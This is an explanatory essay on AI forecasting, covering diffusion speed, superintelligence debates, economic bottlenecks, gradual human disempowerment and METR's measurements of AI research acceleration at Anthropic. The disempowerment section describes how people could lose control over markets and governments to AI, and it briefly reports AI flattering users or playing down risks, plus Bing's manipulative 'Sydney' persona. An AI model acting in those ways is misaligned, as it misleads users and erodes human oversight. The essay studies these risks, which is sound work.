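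Narayanan and Kapoor cite the example of ChatGPT, whose users could for nearly a year choose models that reason at length before answering. On a given day, only 7% of paying users and fewer than 1% of free users did so, according to figures that the publisher O'Reilly attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which decided automatically when to reason. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that products matter as much as models. But a single software update was enough to remove a barrier that had lasted almost a year.

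They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was made by Epic, a medical records software company, and seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the tool picked out the right one 63% of the time, compared with the 76% or more that Epic advertised. Guessing would get 50%. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the tool did no better than guessing when it used only data from before doctors began tests or treatment. It may have been detecting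 that doctors already suspected sepsis.

This is good evidence that AI needs testing where people will use it, but weaker evidence that danger slows adoption. The sepsis tool came with records software that hospitals already had, and it was widely used before outside researchers exposed its problems.

A common objection to the comparison with electricity is that AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. *AI is not normal technology* argues that smartphones, social media and search engines are better comparisons, and that they spread in years, not decades.

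Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a tool is different from diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. The number of users also doesn't show how much they use AI or what for. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

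They accept that instant access probably makes diffusion slightly faster, but the effect may be larger than that. Buying and installing equipment took up a good part of the time that earlier technologies needed to spread, and most AI users can skip this step. Users still have to learn how to use AI and reorganise their work around it.

### Adaptation

A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing steam with electric power and changing nothing else, which didn't work. The gains came after they realised they could send power to wherever a machine needed it, and so arrange the whole factory around an assembly line. Firms also had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers, and countries needed new labour laws. Narayanan says this took 40 years. He expects something similar with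 AI, and thinks companies hoping to simply put an AI agent in an employee's place are repeating the factory owners' mistake.

The economist Paul Krugman agrees that electrification, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, is a good example, and says that studying it helped economists predict how long computers would take to raise productivity. But he thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. The great rise in productivity after the Second World War didn't depend on radical new technology. The rise that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. Because the cases are so few and so different, 40 years is at best a rough guide to how long AI might take.

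AI also differs from an electric motor because it can help with its own adoption. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas people had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. For instance, AI could write the software that connects it to a company's records, or teach the staff to use it. Start-ups and lightly regulated countries might adopt it first and force their competitors to follow.

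Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the remaining barriers are laws, liability and coordination problems, which better technology doesn't remove. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in the delay. They also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick. Their answer is convincing for hospitals, courts and airports, but less so for a new, lightly regulated firm, which has no old procedures to replace and needs few people's agreement.

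AI laboratories face even fewer of these limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. The people who build these tools also use them, and a computer can quickly test much of the code. Kevin Scott of Microsoft says software agents improve so fast because they can rapidly test and refine their work, but he warns against expecting equally fast deployment everywhere.

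AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts, though. If AI speeds up that research, models could improve quickly while most institutions are still adapting to much older ones.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts much of the argument about speed. It judges Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it objects that slow adoption reflects how institutions work, not what they are adopting. It argues that AI could spread gradually and still change human life more than any earlier technology, because AI can think and act itself, whereas earlier technologies helped people do so.

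### Why they reject "superintelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They prefer to focus on power, the ability to change the world. People in the ancient past had much the same brains as people today but could do far less, mostly because they had less knowledge and fewer tools. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI working alone with people working with AI.

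They also think AI has little room to surpass people at most tasks. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limits on what people can do. In chess the limit is computation, so computers can far surpass people. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task. In medical research it is missing knowledge, which somebody has to get from the world. No intelligence could predict some things well, such as the exact weather a year ahead, which depends on tiny differences in the atmosphere that grow into large ones.

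Critics reply that comparing AI with "people plus AI" guarantees the result, because any improvement in AI helps both sides. Chess shows that people can stop improving on what a computer does alone. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams that each paired a person with a computer, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams could beat the best computers. *AI is not normal technology* estimates that the human partner had stopped adding anything by about 2013.

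Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as an exception because fast calculation decides the game. But speed isn't the obstacle in predicting protein shapes. According to the same critique, human methods for this task levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. So a long plateau in human performance may mean only that people have run out of ideas.

Their essay also made two predictions that are easier to check. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. By May 2026, *AI is not normal technology* had cited evidence against both. The Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models beat the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters, a gap that would close by mid-2027 if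 the trend continued. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than a human opponent in debates when it had personal information about its audience. Neither result quite refutes the predictions, because matching the best forecasters would not mean outperforming them, and winning a debate isn't the same as persuading people to act against their own interests. But both make it look less certain that AI can't do much better than trained people at these tasks.

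AI could have an enormous effect without being cleverer than the best people. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility of a company making a million copies of its best engineer. The definition from Genewein and colleagues, which compares AI with tens of thousands of coordinated experts, allows for this kind of advantage and is at least coherent. Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that such a system would change the world more slowly than its abilities suggest.

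### Self-improvement and sudden change

Scott Alexander replied to the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But in a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

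Narayanan made the same exception in his keynote, saying the framework is correct and useful unless there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. But he said that nothing an AI company achieves in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, an economic transformation and superintelligence as four separate developments, though people often assume that the first would lead almost automatically to the rest. In his view, none of them guarantees any of the others.

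"Self-improvement" could mean that an AI system tries thousands of small changes to its design and keeps those that work, which Narayanan considers little more than an automated search for better settings. It could also mean that AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve it. He expects rapid gains in things a computer can measure, such as speed and efficiency, but not in creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. AI proofs such as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations suggest that he underrated AI's creativity in mathematics. But a computer can check proofs, so they are weaker evidence about fields where good ideas are hard to recognise.

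His team is testing research ability more directly. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that human researchers have already studied but not yet written about publicly, so the agents can't look up the answer. The people who spent months on the problem then judge the agents' work.

Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades even if models stop improving, as people make it reliable, connect it to existing systems and change the rules. He thinks no single advance in ability will do all this at once. Clinical trials of a new medicine, for instance, can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

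The evidence so far fits this view. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect much the same before their fast decade begins.

Narayanan's claim about jobs also depends heavily on the word "suddenly". Clinical trials may delay new medicines for a decade, but they don't protect accountants or translators. If most office jobs changed beyond recognition over five years, few workers, schools or governments could adapt in time, even though no laboratory milestone had ended those jobs overnight.

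## Two views in between: bottlenecks, and a gradual loss of human influence

Even if AI research speeds up enormously, many economists expect the slowest steps to set the pace for the whole economy. Other researchers think people could gradually lose influence over markets, governments and culture even if no AI system tries to seize power.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

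speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 stay the same, and the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other work would still take 20 days, so the project can never go more than five times faster.

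Past a certain point, extending AI to more of the work helps more than making it faster. If AI did 80 days of a 100-day project a hundred times faster, the whole project would go 4.8 times faster. If it did 90 days of the work only ten times faster, the project would go 5.3 times faster. For a century of progress to fit into a decade, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work, however capable it was.

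The law assumes the remaining 20 days are fixed, but people can often drop slow steps or do several at once. Its limit therefore applies to one way of organising the work, and a better way may have a higher limit.

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company, applies the same reasoning to organisations. In *When AI builds itself*, it described three possible futures in June 2026:

- AI stops improving at about today's level but spreads widely. A company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. The institute thinks this is unlikely, because none of its measures of ability have levelled off.
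- AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The institute thinks this is where things are probably heading, largely because of data from inside Anthropic.
- AI designs its own successors. Its progress then depends on the supply of computing power and on how quickly it finds better algorithms.

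By Amdahl's law, the second future requires AI to speed up nearly all of each person's work: at least 99% for them to get through 100 times as much, and 99.9% for 1,000 times as much. The institute's own examples show how quickly the remaining work becomes a bottleneck. Anthropic's staff already struggle to review all the code that AI writes. After one of the company's models found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks, repairing them became the slow part.

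Even if AI fully takes over its own development, the institute expects bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people. More intelligence can't speed up elections, long-term drug studies or the years it takes to become old friends. Jack Clark, who co-wrote this forecast, also expects self-improving AI to fit ten years of change into one. The two views seem compatible only if the tenfold acceleration applies mainly to research and software.

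### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the slow steps "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

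How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of some tasks still produces only finite output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if machines could do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share c of the economy, output is multiplied by:

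(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to three cases.

| σ | Software (2% of the economy) | Half of all paid work (a third of the economy) | Tasks worth 95% of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% more output | 19% more | 3.6 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2% more | 50% more | 20 times as much |
| 0.75 | 6% more | 3.4 times as much | 8,000 times as much |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

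Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1 − c), which is the maximum speedup in Amdahl's law. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment, which amounts to setting σ to 1.

The table understates the gains in one respect. If AI took over half of all paid work, the people who used to do it could move into the remaining tasks, and output would rise further. The value of 0.3 for σ, which measures how well machines and workers replace each other, is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, and nobody has measured σ for AI that can do nearly any mental task.

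#### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a family spends $50 a week on things that AI can produce and $50 on care for an elderly parent. If prices in the first group fall to a tenth of what they were and the family buys the same amounts, its weekly spending falls from $100 to $55. Another tenfold drop in those prices lowers spending only to $50.50, because care already accounts for $50 of the $55.

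Care may also become more expensive. As other workers become more productive and earn more, care homes have to raise wages to keep their staff, even though each carer still looks after the same number of people.

Research can have the same problem. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by another economist, Benjamin Jones, who argues that research steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can speed up the production of ideas.

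#### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

To find out which tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when automation reached them. They call this measurement "heroic". Their main estimate is that, across private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation happened at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

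They then simulated the future in two ways, letting automation speed up both production and research. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at 2%.

Jones and Tonetti simulate what happens if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Economic growth starts at 4.2% a year and approaches 10% by 2040. In one simulation, machines can eventually do every essential task, and incomes become infinite before 2060. In the other, some essential tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. Jones and Tonetti regard both simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

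Weak links could also make some dangers arrive sooner. Jones points out that breaking one link can do enormous damage, so somebody could use AI to attack the financial system or a virus laboratory long before AI makes most people much richer.

### Why economists disagree

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. This is one of the lowest well-known estimates of AI's effect on growth. He explained in Fortune (2024) that he expected AI to meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of tasks in the American economy and to raise productivity on those by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives roughly his ten-year figure.

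The estimate depends heavily on how many tasks AI affects. Acemoglu based it on the evidence available in 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of work by themselves. Jones and Tonetti note that other economists questioned some of his data and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate.

Other models allow far faster growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) concluded that AI that could broadly replace human labour could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times faster. They found none of nine counterarguments decisive, but thought high confidence was unjustified because of regulation or shortages of land, energy and equipment.

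*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two feedback loops. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

These results differ so much mainly because economists make different assumptions about the work people still do. Acemoglu assumed that AI would leave more than 95% of tasks largely unchanged for a decade. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over more tasks each year, but doing more of those tasks hardly makes up for a shortage of the others. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI reaches the remaining tasks fast enough.

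Past data can't settle how fast that would be, because no earlier machine could replace people in nearly every task. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, uses a single fixed number for how well AI can replace human work. Its creators write that the real relationship is probably much more complicated and will change over time. The model also leaves out laws that could reserve some work, such as judging court cases, for people.

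Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones's essay to argue that AI will probably have only a modest effect on growth for the next decade or two. That looks like a reasonable central guess, since no company has yet fully automated software research and robots still do little skilled manual work. But it depends on how soon AI can do the remaining tasks, and rapid progress in AI research over the next decade could prove it wrong.

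Bottlenecks also protect wages. As long as the economy can't do without some human work, people who do it can charge more as everything else becomes plentiful. Trammell and Korinek review economists' models of full automation and find that it would sharply raise growth and reduce workers' share of income, while wages could rise or fall. In some simulations, wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that people were economically secure.

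### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control to AI without the sudden takeover that most such scenarios involve. Markets, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. The need for work is easy to overlook because it has never gone away. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, much of the pressure to serve people disappears.

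"Gradual" here means there is no single moment of takeover. The process might still take only a few years, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*.

#### The economy

Consumers buy about 70% of what the American economy produces, and workers receive about 60% of its income. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because customers have earned some themselves. If AI does most of the work, workers lose most of their income, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

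Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push firms in this direction even if nobody wanted the result. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. The change may also begin before AI can do the work, because students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace.

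Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might live better than today, supported by investments or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people couldn't afford necessities, even though entertainment was almost free.

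#### Governments

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is partly why rulers educated their populations and gave them political rights. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

States that live mainly on oil give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. The effect isn't automatic. Norway remained a democracy after discovering oil, though it already had strong democratic institutions.

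AI could also replace the soldiers and officials who might disobey, and help police stop protests before they grow. Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain what existing laws mean.

#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs and customs as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them. Some harmful ideas spread, but groups that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail, and the ideas died out with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading an idea no matter how much it harmed the people who believed it.

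In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and the stories became part of the text that companies used to train later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The episode did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through human culture.

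Human culture might flourish even as it loses influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom have used modern technology to strengthen their traditions but have little power in the countries where they live.

#### How the problems reinforce one another

Governments can regulate markets, and public opinion can restrain governments, so a problem in one area needn't spread to the others. But the same connections can do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use those profits to oppose any law that would stop them.

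Solving one problem can also make another worse. Suppose people lose their wages and the government supports them by taxing AI companies. This prevents poverty, but people now depend on the government for income, while it no longer depends on them for taxes. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would have more control over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct power instead would make the government more vulnerable to whatever AI had persuaded them to believe.

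### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson of Forethought, who also worked on the explosive growth model, makes several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes. He agrees that people may stop earning wages, but argues that somebody will still own the companies and the chips. If AI receives no wages, all the income goes to human owners, and if it does, governments can tax those wages. He therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful, but doesn't expect humanity as a whole to lose power.

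Ownership, however, protects people only while a government enforces it. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but people who live entirely on investments or state payments can't. People can also keep legal ownership after losing real control. The British tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. This example partly supports Davidson too, because English kings lost much of their power in violent conflicts that nobody could have missed.

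Most people would lose their influence whether it passed to a few hundred owners or to nobody in particular. The disagreement about ownership matters more for prevention, because stopping a small group from taking control requires different measures from managing competition that nobody controls.

Davidson also doubts that the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power. There may be only a few dozen of them, and if their AI systems were honest, they would get plenty of warning. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though AI works as intended is about ten times less likely than one in which a few people seize power or AI acts against its developers' intentions.

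A warning may not be enough to make leaders slow down if each fears that a rival will carry on. They would also have to agree on how to share the benefits of slowing down. Some might accept losing control later in return for great wealth and power now. Institutions can also have their own interests, so an AI system that faithfully served a ministry might not serve the minister or the public.

A different objection is that handing decisions to AI could be good for people. People are often selfish and badly informed, and a trustworthy AI system might make better decisions. But the benefit depends on whom the AI serves. Government AI that obeyed only the president could turn a republic into a dictatorship, while AI that served the state as an institution might leave no person with real power over it.

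Davidson also argues that people will have time to respond, since a gradual problem gives them a chance to understand it with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the process could weaken the usual ways of responding. Strikes work because employers need workers, and protests work partly because governments need people's cooperation. That risk makes early action more valuable, but it doesn't show that people would wait until they had lost those options.

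Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of the argument himself and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival groups of countries. Customers choose AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks, and they gradually come to believe that AI should be free to pursue its own goals. Careful people fall behind because they use AI less.

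Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that arguments like these include only the forces that make the problem worse and leave out organised resistance and conflict, which have often changed how societies used new technologies. People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and all withdraw their money at once. In the same way, fear of superintelligence could cause political upheaval before anyone builds it.

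This makes a quiet, steady decline less likely, although conflict could end badly too. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect competition to overcome it, since countries and companies that refuse to use AI would fall behind. Their case is weakest on how strong that pressure will be, because they give few concrete examples of decisions in which competition would force leaders to act against their own survival.

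Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring people's influence directly, starting with workers' share of national income. That share can fall for reasons other than AI. In the data that Jones and Tonetti use for American private business, it fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023, before AI could have had much effect, although Kulveit and colleagues describe it as stable for more than a century. More specific measures would be the share of major company decisions that AI makes without human approval and the amount of money it spends unsupervised.

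## Is AI progress speeding itself up?

The forecasts so far depend heavily on whether AI will speed up AI research, and people can now roughly measure whether it already has. If it has, models should be improving faster than before, and extra chips, money and staff shouldn't fully explain the difference. Until 2026, most of the evidence came from public tests. Since then, AI companies have started publishing figures about their own research, and Anthropic has let outsiders inspect its internal data.

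### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method behind the best-known public measure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do the work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need. One way to write it is:

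chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1, an agent would succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an agent spends on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

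In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, which produced the 131-day doubling time since 2023 mentioned earlier. The old tasks gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole record and 165 days since 2023, so about half of the apparent speed-up came from newer models improving faster and the other half from changing the tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper.

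METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models precisely. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that an agent fails about as often as it succeeds, and few of its tasks are now that hard. Only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under three hours to over twelve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level, so the chart can't show whether progress has sped up since.

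The tasks are also much tidier than most work, since each comes with complete instructions and a computer can score the answer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks rarely include penalties for mistakes or require dealing with anyone else, and that the people who set the human times were a small and biased sample. Witkin concludes that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers. METR says its times suit a new hire who doesn't know the project, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote in January 2026 that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

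These problems cast more doubt on the number of hours than on the trend, because every model is tested on the same tasks and METR found similar growth in other fields. But if AI has improved faster on these tasks than on others because a computer can score them, the trend is also too steep.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Public tests also miss the models that companies use before releasing them. To study those models, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave the staff test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

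The main public measure is an index that Anthropic builds from many tests, based on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The calculation estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five points on Epoch's version correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. A straight line on the index therefore represents exponential growth in the time horizon, and a steeper line means the doublings are coming faster.

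METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company had made about two years of progress at the earlier rate. After considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

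Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and their scores make that reading harder to defend.

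#### Computing power and the 80% estimate

Anthropic trained its newer models with more computing power, but it had been adding computing power all along. Steady growth in computing power would help scores rise steadily. To speed up that rise, it would have had to grow faster than before. METR examined the figures for each kind of training and was confident that this hadn't caused the acceleration.

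CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported an estimate, described as very uncertain, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains part of the reasoning. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Staff described trying ten ideas at once and keeping whichever worked.

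The timing is weaker evidence than it looks that AI is speeding up its own progress. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Anthropic, which interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview and attributed those gains to human research. So AI's help can explain much more of what happened later in 2026 than of that first jump.

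For now, AI mostly assists human researchers. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. But Rodriguez reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions freely and say that they depended on material it couldn't share. It acknowledges that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. Even with the full data, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

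Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a road map", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a plausible reason for withholding them, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80% estimate. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors.

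However, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. The company reaches its threshold for stronger safety measures when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, the August report put the acceleration below that threshold, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold.

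### How the index could mislead

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in fitting the line but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. The index relies on tasks with checkable answers, and METR doesn't know how far messier work has sped up. Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

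Rodriguez describes a more specific explanation from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Todd had made a similar point in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in the spring. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large, and a company can't repeat an increase like that every few months.

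Ord's explanation doesn't contradict METR's finding on computing power, because a company can increase its total computing power steadily and still put an unusually large share of it into one model. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the confidential evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. It also repeated the analysis with different tests, models and statistical methods, and nearly every version gave a figure close to two.

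Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI. On the other side, Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of the software feedback loop appeared earlier, tried to check METR's finding with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

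Anthropic may partly have been catching up, since its speed-up looks smaller when compared with its rivals' models than with its own earlier ones. OpenAI's figures support this. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the leading models in OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The two estimates cover different periods and use different data, but OpenAI's is less than 1.2 times Epoch's. If a five-point gain still corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon is doubling about every 3.7 months instead of every 4.3, a much smaller change than METR found at Anthropic.

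Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that separate trends for reasoning models and other models best fit the data on three of four measures, and the trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Companies had changed how they trained and ran their models, and such a change can speed up progress for a while.

The index could equally understate how fast AI is improving. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests aren't rising much faster than before, although AI has started to solve problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades. Once a model gets nearly every test question right, further progress has little effect on its score.

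### Research work at Anthropic and OpenAI

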